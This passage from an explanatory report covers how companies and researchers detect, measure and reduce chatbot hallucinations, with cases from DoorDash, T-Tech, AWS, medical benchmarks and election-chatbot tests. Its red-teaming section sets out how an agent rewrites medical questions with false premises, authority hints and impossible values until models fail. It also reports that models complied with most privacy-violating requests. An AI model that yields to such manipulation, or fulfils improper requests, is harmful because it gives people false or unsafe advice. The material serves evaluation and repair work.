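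SelfCheckGPT in its full form needs even more computation. Its test passages averaged eight sentences, so comparing each sentence with 20 extra versions took an average of 160 comparisons per passage. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) roughly estimates, from published set-ups, that sampling five extra answers typically takes 20 seconds or more per passage.

Checking against search results takes more work with every claim, because each one needs its own evidence and verdict, as *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) points out. Running the checks in parallel can remove most of the delay, but it does not reduce the number of searches. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) cut the time to check one answer from two minutes to less than five seconds by sending claims and searches in batches to a pool of models.

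The searches can also cost far more than the writing. *VEX-Bench* (2026) estimated that an article from a cheap model cost about 0.1 cents to write and more than 20 cents to fact-check. Across all models, web searches made up about two thirds of the checking cost. At 20 cents each, checking 10,000 support replies a month would cost $2,000. A short reply about a sofa should need fewer searches than an article, though.

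Cheaper checks exist for narrower tasks. Haque and colleagues cite MiniCheck, a small model that checks claims against documents about as well as GPT-4 at one four-hundredth of the cost. If the facts are already in a database, ordinary software can compare claims with them. The rule-based checker in *VERITYGATE* (2026) typically verified 14 claims against structured data in about nine millionths of a second. A shop could check return periods and prices this way and keep the slower methods for statements that don't fit in a table.

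*HALLMARK* (2026) found that letting a model use tools to check citations cost two to five times as much as a single call, without a matching gain in accuracy. It recommends model-based checks mainly where errors are common or a person reviews the flagged items. If only 10 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, the checker from the earlier example catches 8 of them but also blocks about 50 correct ones, so roughly six out of seven blocked drafts are correct.

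## A filter and a judge in customer support: DoorDash

DoorDash, a US delivery company, runs a lightweight test on every draft from its support chatbot and uses a more computationally demanding check only on drafts that fail. The chatbot helps "Dashers", the independent contractors who carry orders from shops and restaurants to customers. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024), who work at DoorDash, describe the system in *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation*. They credit this two-step guardrail with a 90% cut in hallucinations, but publish too little for an outsider to check the figure.

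### One reply on its way through the guardrail

DoorDash's older automated support followed pre-built paths and could resolve only a small share of problems quickly. The company also had help articles, but they were all in English, and Dashers struggled to find the right one. The chatbot uses those articles to answer questions.

Suppose a Dasher explains over several messages that a restaurant is closed, and asks about pay. The example is invented, but the steps are DoorDash's.

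1. The system condenses the conversation into a summary: "restaurant closed on arrival, asks about pay".
2. It searches for similar past cases. Each one points to the article that resolved it, and the system puts that article into the prompt.
3. The model drafts a reply: "Report the closure in the app and you will receive half of the pay."
4. In-house software slides a window along the article and measures how close each segment is in meaning to the draft. If one matches closely, the draft skips the next step.
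5. Otherwise, a language model reads the draft, the article and the conversation. It judges whether the article supports the draft, whether the draft fits the conversation, and whether it complies with company policy.
6. If the draft fails, the system can write a new one and check that, or hand the Dasher to a human agent.

DoorDash first tried a more sophisticated guardrail model, but it slowed replies and used so many tokens that it was too expensive. The two-stage version still adds a noticeable delay when the system has to rewrite a draft and check it again. Since relatively few drafts are bad, Jia and colleagues suggest handing the conversations that produce them to human agents.

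DoorDash blocks a draft only if both the similarity test and the model flag it, whereas with two ordinary checkers in a row, either can block it. This saves money and reduces false alarms, but any wrong draft that passes the similarity test goes out. If that test flags 90% of wrong drafts and the model catches 90% of those, together they catch only 81%.

Similarity is also poor at catching small differences that matter. If the article promised full pay, a reply that said "half of the pay" would probably still score as a close match. The test should work better on replies that aren't based on the article at all. DoorDash's model sometimes gave such replies, repeating outdated or false information about the company that it had learned in training, possibly from sites such as Reddit and Quora.

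### The 90% and 99% claims

Jia and colleagues write that the guardrail reduced hallucinations by 90% and "potentially severe compliance issues" by 99%. They do not give the rates before or after, so the 90% reduction could be a fall from 20% to 2% or from 1% to 0.1%. They also do not say how many answers they examined or who labelled them.

If a model judge did the counting, it may have missed the same errors as the guardrail, which would make the reduction look larger than it was. The post also does not report how many good drafts the guardrail blocked or how many more conversations went to human agents. These figures matter because a company can remove most hallucinations by letting the chatbot answer very little.

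A later post, *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026), reports that DoorDash's human reviewers still found hallucinations in early launches of its newer chatbots. The chatbots misread data fields or suggested policies that did not exist, a mistake the software company Cursor's support agent made in public.

The team suspected that raw logs and tool results were crowding the prompt, so it replaced them with a structured summary called the "case state". Language models played customers, which let the team try dozens of versions of the summary. The team could run more than 200 simulated conversations in under five minutes.

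Hallucinations in these simulations fell by 90%. Warne and colleagues say the result carried over to live traffic, but again they give no absolute rates. The test scenarios came from conversations in which the chatbot had failed, so the gain on ordinary conversations could be smaller. Still, a cleaner prompt prevents errors before the chatbot drafts a reply, without making the customer wait for another check.

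### Five designs for a complaints chatbot

*HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) compares five versions of a chatbot that advises Indian consumers on complaints, the kind of comparison DoorDash did not publish. All five used retrieval and the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Another model played the customer, and a detector, also called HalluDetect, counted unsupported statements.

| Design | Model calls per reply | Flagged statements per turn | Chats with at least one |
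|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval only | 2 | 0.82 | 60% |
| Stricter instructions | 2 | 0.77 | 63% |
| Stricter instructions, then an editor revises the draft | 3 | 0.45 | 57% |
| Stricter instructions, then a check of each claim | 4 | 0.59 | 50% |
| Separate roles, such as receptionist and lawyer | 3 | 0.42 | 47% |

Stricter instructions made little difference. Adding an editor cut flagged statements by 42%, well short of DoorDash's 90%, though the editor rewrites drafts while DoorDash's guardrail blocks them. The design with separate roles did best, but the test was small. The percentages in the last column are consistent with 30 chats per design, which would put the best design only four chats ahead of the plain version.

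The detector was also unreliable. When people checked its work on real conversations between legal experts and the plain chatbot, it had found 81% of the hallucinations using Llama and 94% using GPT-4o mini. But only about 55% and 54% of the statements it flagged, respectively, were hallucinations. If those figures also held in the simulated chats, the plain chatbot's 0.82 flags per turn would correspond to roughly 0.5 real hallucinations per turn. The annotators used HalluDetect's flags while labelling, which may have inflated the 81% and 94% figures.

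Two older detectors, LettuceDetect and HHEM 2.1, had a recall of at least 97% but a precision of about 30%. They tended to flag polite offers, questions and common-sense remarks because no document contained them. HalluDetect retrieves twice as many documents as the chatbot, then scores each suspect statement from 1 to 5 for severity and drops those below 4. It still flagged an email address the customer had supplied and missed a wrong street address for an Air India office.

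The detector uses about 2.5 times as many tokens as the chatbot. Anaokar and colleagues suggest using it in real time, but in their cost analysis they recommend it for checking conversations afterwards.

### When correct answers fail the check

A groundedness filter can also reject a true statement because the documents are incomplete. The technology company T-Tech found this when it built a support agent for a bank's referral programme. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) checked 8,680 factual claims in replies by human operators. About a quarter were not fully supported by the documents and customer records available to the chatbot.

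Most of these claims were probably not mistakes. A manual review suggested that operator errors affected at most about 5% of the examples inspected. Operators could see records that the chatbot could not, and the checker sometimes missed evidence that was there. On 100 test examples, a third of its flags were false alarms.

T-Tech used the failures to repair its documents. For example, operators had been telling customers how long a status update would take, but the knowledge base did not include this information, so an editor added that it takes up to 96 hours. DoorDash similarly uses its judge's findings to correct misleading wording in its articles. Without such repairs, a stricter filter would mostly make the chatbot refuse questions that staff can answer.

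### Turning a policy into logic

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a different kind of guardrail, Automated Reasoning checks, which tests answers with formal logic. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain it with an invented park's admission policy:

- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Seniors get 40% off, but any discount adds a $10 fee.
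- Visitors can pay up to half the price with credits, which cost $0.60 per dollar of value. Using credits caps the discount at 25%.
- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

A language model translates these rules into logic in advance, and an employee can correct the result. One rule becomes "if low season, then admission fee = 0.75 × base fee". When the chatbot answers a question, three models each translate the exchange into premises P (what the customer said) and a claim C (what the chatbot concluded). By default, all three translations have to agree. A solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas, then compares them with the policy rules M:

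| Result | Condition |
|---|---|
| Valid | M and P together imply C |
| Invalid | M and P together imply that C is false |
| Satisfiable | C could be true or false, depending on something unstated |

Suppose a senior asks whether $35.40 is enough for a low-season visit, and the chatbot says no. Without credits, the visit costs (37.50 × 0.60 + 10) × 1.10 = $35.75, so the answer looks right. With credits, the price before tax is 37.50 × 0.75 + 10 = $38.125. The senior can cover $15 of this with credits that cost $9 and pay the other $23.125 in cash. The total is (9 + 23.125) × 1.10 = $35.34, within the budget. The solver finds this case and returns "satisfiable". Two Claude models from 2025 judged the chatbot's "no" to be correct.

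AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) does not define the accuracy in its title. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) describes it as accuracy "at detecting correct responses", which sounds as though the system recognises 99% of correct answers. In the research paper, the figure above 99% is something else, which An and colleagues call soundness:

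soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved / all answers checked)

In the paper's main test, the system approved only 179 of 1,689 answers, ten of them wrongly. Its soundness was 99.4%, but that measure counts only wrong approvals as errors, so a check that approved nothing would score 100%. Its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, was 42.4%. The rates below come from the paper's counts.

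| Method | Wrong answers stopped | Right answers not approved | Wrong, as a share of approved answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 98% | 85% | 5.6% |
| Three model judges, all agreeing | 95% | 68% | 7.6% |
| One model judge with extended reasoning | 91% | 45% | 7.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 79% | 14% | 10.8% |

The formal check let through the fewest wrong answers, but a shop that sent only approved answers would hold back 85% of its correct answers. An and colleagues accept this for regulated industries, where a false approval can do far more harm than a delay. The chatbot can revise a rejected answer using the solver's feedback. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%.

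The main test used translated policies that nobody had corrected. In a smaller test on the airline Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of human corrections raised the share of correct answers that the system approved from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. Ryanair generally gives no refund to passengers who miss a flight that operated, but an exception for passengers denied boarding appears elsewhere in the policy. The automatic translation treated the two rules as a contradiction, so the system rejected a correct answer.

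The method suits rules about amounts, dates and eligibility. It cannot determine whether a delay was "reasonable" unless someone defines the word. It also checks only what the policy's variables cover. In an example from AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the statement "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" might pass if no variable records whether a note is genuine.

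The checks support only US English and take 5 to 15 seconds on average. They return findings and leave blocking the answer to the developer. In June 2026, AWS still advertised "up to 99% accuracy" in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). A week later, it acknowledged in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that results depend on how well the customer has defined the policy.

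### How well model judges agree with people

DoorDash now gives each judge one narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether the chatbot followed a particular policy. Warne and colleagues argue that answering such a question is much easier than conducting a support conversation. DoorDash staff label a sample of conversations by hand, compare their labels with the judge's verdicts, and revise its prompt until the judge's precision and recall exceed a threshold. Warne and colleagues do not publish the threshold or the results.

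Judges have done well on some narrow tasks. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of invented software features, a judge caught 93% of the hallucinations that people had labelled, and 89% of its flags were correct. The labellers rechecked every case where they disagreed with the judge, which may have led them to change some labels to match the judge's.

On a company's technical support conversations, *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) found that a judge agreed with human experts about hallucination in 88% of 60 sampled turns. That figure is hard to interpret without the hallucination rate. If 10% of answers contain a hallucination, a judge that never flags anything agrees with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

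κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The judge that never flags anything gets (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 as a judge of a university chatbot's answers to 43 questions, mostly about postponing exams. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. The judge's kappa with the human consensus was 0.40 for groundedness and 0.14 for correctness, while pairs of human raters averaged 0.87 and 0.60. Although the judge often disagreed with the human consensus on individual answers, its average groundedness score was only 0.035 points from the human average on a scale from 0 to 2.

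A larger study found much the same. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and human assessors grade how well cited passages supported 6,742 sentences, using a three-grade scale. Their grades matched only 56% of the time. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support in 18% of cases, compared with 35% for the assessors. But the two sets of grades produced similar rankings of the 45 competing systems.

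Human labels are also imperfect. When another person regraded 537 of the sentences, their grades agreed more with GPT-4o's (κ = 0.27) than with the first assessors' (κ = 0.07). *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) likewise found that models scored higher after human adjudicators reviewed disputed labels in two sets of summaries.

A judge is therefore more useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot than for measuring how often either one is wrong. Stoianov and colleagues showed this by giving four judges the same instructions and the same answers from two versions of their agent, one trained to imitate a larger model and the other trained with rewards for supported claims.

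| Judge, from most to least lenient | Answers flagged, reward version | Answers flagged, imitation version |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.7% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.6% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.5% | 14.5% |

All four judges rated the reward version better, but its measured hallucination rate could be 1.5% or 9.5% depending on the judge. A supplier that used Kimi K3 as the judge could advertise a much lower rate without changing the product.

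Comparisons can fail too if the judge measures the wrong thing. T-Tech also trained a version to write more like its operators' templates. A judge calibrated on human preferences chose that version over another in 74% of comparisons, excluding ties. With real customers, it closed 78.6% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 84.4% for the other version.

### Monitoring after release

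DoorDash staff first read thousands of transcripts, then defined five things to monitor: retrieval, accuracy, language, coherence with the conversation, and relevance to the request. A model acting as judge first answers open-ended questions about transcripts, and the team turns common problems into fixed questions or simple text rules. People also review random transcripts to keep the judge calibrated. The team saves a test for each new problem, and a prompt change that fails any of these tests cannot go live.

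A company that knows its judge's recall r and false alarm rate f can estimate the true error rate from the share of answers flagged:

true error rate = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

Suppose the judge flags 90% of wrong answers (r) and 5% of correct ones (f). If it flags 8% of all answers one month and 6.5% the next, the estimated error rate falls by half, from 3.5% to 1.8%, even though flags fall by only about a fifth. The estimate is sensitive to f, which can change when customers start asking about something new, so the company has to keep labelling fresh samples.

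In an eight-day randomised test with about 17,500 conversations in each group, T-Tech's agent closed 80.8% without a human operator, compared with 63.3% for the older bot, which followed fixed paths. T-Tech relied on professional assessors for its final safety figure. They reviewed 722 conversation segments and found a critical error in 0.7%, or about five. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.3% and 1.6%, still well below the company's limit of 5%.

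T-Tech also measured the share of customers who contacted support again within 48 hours, because a conversation can close without the customer getting a correct or even useful answer. That share fell from 34.1% to 28.9%.

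## Red teaming for false answers: an audit of medical models

Red teaming tries to find errors before customers receive them, whereas reading transcripts after release, as DoorDash does, finds them only afterwards. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) automated red teaming for medical models with DAS, a set of software agents that rewrite test questions until a model fails. Nearly every model failed nearly every time, but the headline figures need careful reading because the part of the audit that measured hallucination did not rewrite its questions.

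### Harmful answers and false answers

Red teaming often means searching for harmful content, such as instructions for making a weapon. In these tests the request itself is improper, so the model should refuse. DAS includes such a test, with 81 requests that a model could not fulfill without breaking American or European privacy rules. The models complied with these requests 86% of the time on average, and 67% of the time when instructed to follow privacy law.

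A tester looking for false answers mostly asks questions an honest customer might ask, so a chatbot that refuses everything fails too. The tester also has to know the right answer, because "You have 30 days" looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know the shop's limit. The table shows five common probes, using the furniture shop as the example.

| Probe | Example | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | The customer mentions a guarantee that the shop never offered | Says that it can find no such guarantee |
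| Question with no answer | The customer asks for a sofa's weight, which no document gives | Says that it does not know |
| Outdated rule | The customer asks about a deadline that changed last month | Gives the new deadline |
| Pressure over several turns | The customer keeps insisting that an employee promised a refund | Keeps to the policy, or fetches an employee |
| Rare combination | A clearance sofa arrives damaged, and the buyer paid partly by gift card | Applies all the relevant rules together |

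The invented blood tests that Omar and colleagues used were false premises. Voting rules are a good source of outdated premises. Nevada has allowed voters to register on election day since 2019, but four of five chatbots got this wrong in a test that the Associated Press (2024) reported. Rare combinations are difficult because documents usually state each rule separately, and nobody has written down what happens when three of them apply at once.

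The US standards agency NIST covers both kinds of failure in its Generative AI Profile. Autio, Schwartz and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, list "confabulation", their word for confidently stated false content, among 12 risks of generative AI. Their description of red teaming includes searching for inaccurate outputs as well as harmful ones. They note that the results depend on the red team's expertise, and warn against judging a system from narrow or anecdotal tests. For the furniture shop, the most useful expert is probably someone who handles returns. The framework behind the profile is voluntary.

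### How DAS rewrites a question

DAS changes its questions most thoroughly in the part that starts from MedQA, a public set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Pan and colleagues tested 16 models on it, including OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's medical model MedGemma.

1. The model answers the original question. Only questions it gets right stay in the test, 100 for each model.
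2. An attacking agent, which runs on o3, reads the question and the model's earlier answers. It picks from six permitted changes and checks that the new version still has a definite answer.
3. The model answers the changed question. If it is wrong, the test ends and counts as a failure.
4. If the model is right, the agent goes back to the original question and tries a different change. It has five rounds and can combine several changes in the last two.

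The agent can replace the correct option with "none of these", add more wrong options, or ask which treatments are unsuitable instead of which is best. It can insert irrelevant details, or remarks that favour a wrong option, such as a claim that most colleagues would choose it. It can also replace a measurement with a physically impossible one. This false premise is easier to catch than those the Mount Sinai group used, because the model gets an extra option for impossible information and instructions on when to choose it.

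The models' median score on the original questions was 86%. Under attack, a median of 94% of the correct answers became wrong. The lowest rate was 69%, for OpenAI's o4-mini.

These figures count a failure if any of up to five attempts succeeds, which makes them much higher than the rate for a single question. If each attempt had an independent 43% chance of fooling the model, then

chance of at least one failure in five = 1 − (1 − 0.43)⁵ ≈ 0.94

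The real attempts were not independent, and most models failed within three rounds, so the chance of failure per attempt was probably higher than 43%. But the audit allowed up to five attempts, while a doctor may ask a question only once.

Asking for the unsuitable options was the most effective change, turning 60% of answers wrong on average. It also makes the question harder, because the model has to name every unsuitable option and a partial list counts as an error. Pan and colleagues place this change among the least realistic and treat it as a test of understanding. They consider typing errors in a patient's data and misinformation from patients much more likely in practice.

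A few of the rewritten questions were faulty. Two physicians checked 100 examples of each of three kinds of change and judged 97% valid for impossible measurements, 96% for reversed questions and 86% for extra options. There were too few faulty questions to explain a 94% failure rate, but they could matter when comparing two models with similar scores.

### Fixed scores and changing tests

Pan and colleagues then tried 192 cases from HealthBench, an OpenAI test that grades models' free-text answers against criteria set by physicians. The best model, o3, scored only 42% before any attack. For each of the top six models, an agent chose a criterion that the model had met and changed the prompt once to try to make the model fail it. This worked 76% of the time on average, and o3 was no more resistant than the others.

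The researchers call the difference between exam scores and these results the "Benchmarking Gap", and suggest that models have partly memorised the exam. That is plausible for MedQA, which has been public for years. They also cite the change in rankings. GPT-4o did well on MedQA but dropped considerably on HealthBench, while MedGemma rose.

However, the two tests require different skills, so the rankings would change somewhat even without memorisation. Human doctors would also lose marks if an examiner could rewrite each question until they got it wrong. To measure memorisation, one would compare scores on the old exam questions with scores on new ones of the same difficulty, leaving both sets unchanged. The DAS results support the narrower conclusion that a high exam score is a poor guide to how a model copes with misleading input, which is still useful for a hospital to know.

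The same audit also tested for bias. Adding one sentence that hinted at a different decision, for example by citing a senior doctor's opinion, changed the model's choice in 81% of cases. Changing the patient's identity, language or emotional tone did so in about 24%. Many of these questions have no agreed right answer, so a changed choice is not always a mistake, but the appeal to authority had much the same effect as in *MedMisBench*.

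### What the hallucination figure measures

For hallucination, DAS used 131 fixed prompts from an earlier red-teaming exercise at Stanford. Pan and colleagues kept them because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had hallucinated on every one. They left the prompts unchanged because their other tests already covered rewriting techniques. The results therefore show how newer models handle prompts that made older ones hallucinate, not how often a doctor would encounter hallucinations in a normal week.

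A detector graded the answers. GPT-4o coordinates seven checkers that run on o3, each looking for one type of error:

- false or outdated medical facts
- wrong, misrepresented or fabricated references
- faulty clinical reasoning
- neglect, distortion or invention of details from the case
- harmful or unsafe recommendations
- failure to follow instructions
- other inaccuracies, such as confusing gender with biological sex

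This is much broader than a fabricated answer, because an answer can ignore a formatting instruction without stating anything false. The categories still help a repair team, since a fabricated reference and an ignored allergy need different fixes.

The coordinating model always calls the fact and safety checkers. It then writes its own version of an ideal answer, compares the tested model's answer with it, and calls other checkers where the two differ. If the ideal answer contains an error, a correct answer from the tested model could look wrong.

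The published averages are 62.6% for the nine models that the audit classes as proprietary and 72.5% for six open ones, or 66.6% overall. Yet the abstract reports rates "exceeding 74%". The difference probably comes from a correction for the detector's mistakes. In a trial on 260 answers, the detector caught about 83% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged about 20% of the good ones. The formula for estimating a true error rate from a judge's flags then gives

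(0.666 − 0.20) / (0.832 − 0.20) ≈ 0.74

Pan and colleagues say they used this correction for their error margins. If this explanation is right, 67% is the share of answers flagged and 74% is the estimated share that were faulty.

The correction depends on how accurately the trial measured the detector's performance. The good answers in that trial were near-ideal ones that physicians had written or checked, and the bad ones came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Telling these apart is easier than judging a mostly sound answer from a 2025 model. The developers also put ten of the bad examples into the checkers' instructions. The detector was therefore probably less accurate on the audited answers than the trial suggested. A version that ran on Claude models agreed much less with the human labels (a kappa of 0.37, compared with 0.64), so the choice of detector could change the result considerably.

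Some of the differences between models are too small to rely on. Models that reason at length hallucinated in 68.7% of answers and the others in 64.7%. Pan and colleagues suggest that an early false premise spreads through the reasoning, which would fit the higher rates of logical errors (26% against 22%) and faulty references (20% against about 15%). But a four-point gap between groups of seven and eight very different models could easily have another cause. The gap between proprietary and open models in false or outdated facts is wider, at 29% against 49%. MedGemma did better in every category than Gemma 3, the general model it is based on, and this comparison is more informative because it holds most other things constant.

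All these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so their rates are out of date.

### Traps that physicians checked

*MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark, built with more attention to the quality of its questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted "hallucination traps" into medical conversations and wrote trick questions about real case reports. The benchmark has 4,695 test items and 20,288 grading criteria. Its 14 types of trap include invented drugs, non-existent guidelines and outdated treatments.

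Sixty licensed physicians from leading Chinese hospitals reviewed the items. One physician checked that each trap was plausible, definitely false and consistent with the surrounding text, and that its criteria matched it. A second physician verified this work, and two more joined if the first two disagreed. Items that failed went back to the model for another attempt.

In one conversation, the trap builds up over several turns. A user reports severe chest pain and sweating. The original assistant reply recommended calling an ambulance, but the rewritten one blames stress and recommends rest. The user then asks how best to relax. A model that helpfully answers this question fails, because passing requires it to contradict what appears to be its own earlier advice.

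The audit uses the case reports to test how models handle questions that have no answer. In one, the model is asked for a tumour's value on an index that does not exist. The model should reject the index, even though every other detail in the report is real.

| Hallucination rate | Conversations | Case reports | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 34.6% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.7% | 32.3% | 33.3% |
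| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.4% | 36.0% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.7% | 53.3% | about 48% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.3% | about 48% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 | 51.3% | 62.4% | 59.0% |

(The two approximate figures are calculated from the others.)

Llama was by far the worst in conversations but beat GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 on case reports. A hospital choosing a model for patient chat should therefore use the conversation results in the first column, and one that wants summaries of records should use the case report results in the second. In conversations, most models accepted invented entities and sources as real, while false claims about established facts caused more errors in the case reports.

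The rates are percentages of criteria failed, not of answers failed. An item has about four criteria, so Claude's 29.1% could mean it failed all of them on 29% of items, or one or two on most items. Some criteria also penalise omissions. For the question about the invented index, a model that rejects the index but doesn't discuss the patient's kidney function still fails a criterion, which counts towards its hallucination rate.

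The physicians checked the questions and criteria, while DeepSeek-R1 graded the answers, including its own. Gemini, which wrote the traps, had the lowest rate on the case reports. Neither fact proves a bias, but a buyer should give little weight to the small differences at the top of that column. Lu and colleagues add that their metric does not measure how much harm an error could do.

### From a finding to a repair

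Listing a chatbot's failures does not make it more accurate until someone fixes them. If a tester finds that the furniture shop's chatbot confirms a guarantee that never existed, the chatbot can keep giving that false answer until someone corrects it.

1. Reproduce the failure. The tester asks the same question ten times and records how often the chatbot gets it wrong.
2. Locate the component that failed. An engineer reads the retrieved passages, the draft and the verdict of each check. If the search missed the page that lists the shop's guarantees, the index or the search needs work. If the model had the page and ignored it, better search will not help.
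3. Repair that component, for example by adding a sentence to the page or a check for product names that are not in the catalogue.
4. Add the question to a permanent test set, along with several rewordings, so that a later change cannot bring the error back unnoticed.
5. Retest on the permanent set and on ordinary questions. A repair that makes the chatbot doubt real guarantees has only replaced one problem with another.

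Repeating the retest matters because the chatbot's answers vary. If it makes the mistake in 30% of runs and the repair did nothing, a single retest will still pass 70% of the time, but ten retests in a row will all pass only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰).

False answers can also come from a chatbot's source of information. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, OpenAI connected ChatGPT to voting data from Democracy Works, which compiles registration rules, deadlines and polling places with state and local officials. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes the connection as live across languages. If it works as intended, it should prevent many outdated answers at once, whereas correcting them one prompt at a time would take years.

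There is little direct evidence that this cycle lowers error rates in everyday use. Pan and colleagues propose feeding the failures that DAS finds back into training, but report no results from doing so. The closest thing to a before-and-after figure comes from DoorDash, which reported a 90% fall for its newer chatbots but gave no absolute rates. Repairing a known error very likely removes it, but it is much less clear how far the benefit extends to untested questions.

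A better study would be simple to design. A company could randomly split the failures its red team finds in half, show its engineers only one half, and compare error rates on the other half before and after the repairs. The study would also need a sample of ordinary questions to find out whether customers noticed any difference.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the repaired chatbot then answers 300 questions without a single error. Its true error rate could still be as high as 1%. If the rate is p and the questions are independent, the chance of no errors in n questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

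(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

This is the 95% upper bound, often called the rule of three.

| Questions without an error | Error rate could still be | Wrong answers in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The rule holds only if the grader catches every error. If it catches only 83% of them, as the detector in DAS did in its trial, the bound for 300 questions rises from 1% to about 1.2%.

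The rule also assumes that the 300 questions are independent. Rewordings of the same question tend to succeed or fail together. Anthropic tested its models before the midterms with more than 600 prompts, but these were about 200 prompts in three variations each. The number of independent trials is therefore somewhere between 200 and 600, perhaps closer to 200.

Most importantly, the questions have to be a random sample of what customers ask. A red team's prompts aren't random, because testers choose them to cause failures. If 40 of 100 attacks succeed, the everyday error rate could still be far below 40%. Even if 300 attacks all fail, the rule of three can't be used to estimate the chatbot's error rate with customers or against a more inventive tester.

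A random sample, by contrast, can miss rare failures. If one customer in 1,000 has a damaged clearance sofa and a gift card, a sample of 300 questions has a 74% chance of containing no such case. The chatbot could get that combination wrong every time and still pass. A shop therefore needs a random sample to estimate the chatbot's error rate and a red team to find rare failures, and it should report the two results separately. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a test of six models on US election questions, likewise separates ordinary questions from adversarial ones. ISD says the test covers ten states and 2,400 responses.

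A permanent test set also becomes less informative over time. Once engineers have fixed every failure in it, a perfect score mainly shows that the old errors have not returned. This is the best argument for tests that change, as those in DAS do. Adding even a few new questions before each release would help.

### Seven chatbots on voting rules

A test from autumn 2026 shows how high error rates can be without any attack. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the test, which covered seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. The researchers took their questions verbatim from Google's autocomplete suggestions. These questions are much closer to a random sample of what voters ask chatbots than a red team's prompts are, though they are not a random sample themselves.

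*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or factually wrong. In 5.9%, the error could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

Gardner puts the share of wrong or outdated answers at a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. If each service contributed equally to the sample, the other four averaged about 7%. The overall figure is therefore not a particularly good estimate for any one service, and a voter's risk of getting a wrong or outdated answer depended heavily on which one they used.

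The services also refused, returned an error or gave no answer more often in Spanish (32% of the time) than for the same questions in English (14%). A test that counted only false statements would have missed this difference. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*, a 2026 study of ChatGPT and Google's AI, found that accuracy was improving but that answers were still incomplete and inconsistent.

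Anthropic disputed the result for Claude. It told NPR (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, 2026) that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the web version. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

The objection is reasonable in principle, because a developer interface, which gives other companies' software access to the model, may lack the consumer chatbot's instructions, searches and filters. In Anthropic's test, Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of midterm questions and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. But a search does not guarantee a correct answer, so those percentages do not refute the nonprofit's finding. Running the same questions through the interface and the chatbot on the same day, and publishing the paired answers, would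 show how much the safeguards contribute.

Companies made the same argument after a similar test in 2024. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that Meta and Google expected their consumer chatbots to reflect their work on voter information better than the developer interface did. Anthropic said its election safeguards would reach its own chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the developer version later.

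For people who use Claude's website, the relevant test is one of the website. But a county election office that builds its own assistant through the developer interface gets the model without some of the protections that the vendor cites in its defence, so the office has to add and test its own.

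## Staged testing before release: GOV.UK Chat

The UK government also built its own assistant on rented models, and tested it for nearly three years before the official launch. GOV.UK Chat answers questions about tax, benefits, driving and other public services, using guidance from the government's website, GOV.UK. The Government Digital Service, which runs the site, built a prototype in July 2023 and launched the chatbot in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026. By the agency's own measure, accuracy rose from 76% to 90% over that period. Some of the remaining errors are hard for users to notice, because the answer gives a general rule and leaves out the limit or exception that matters.

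### The first experiments

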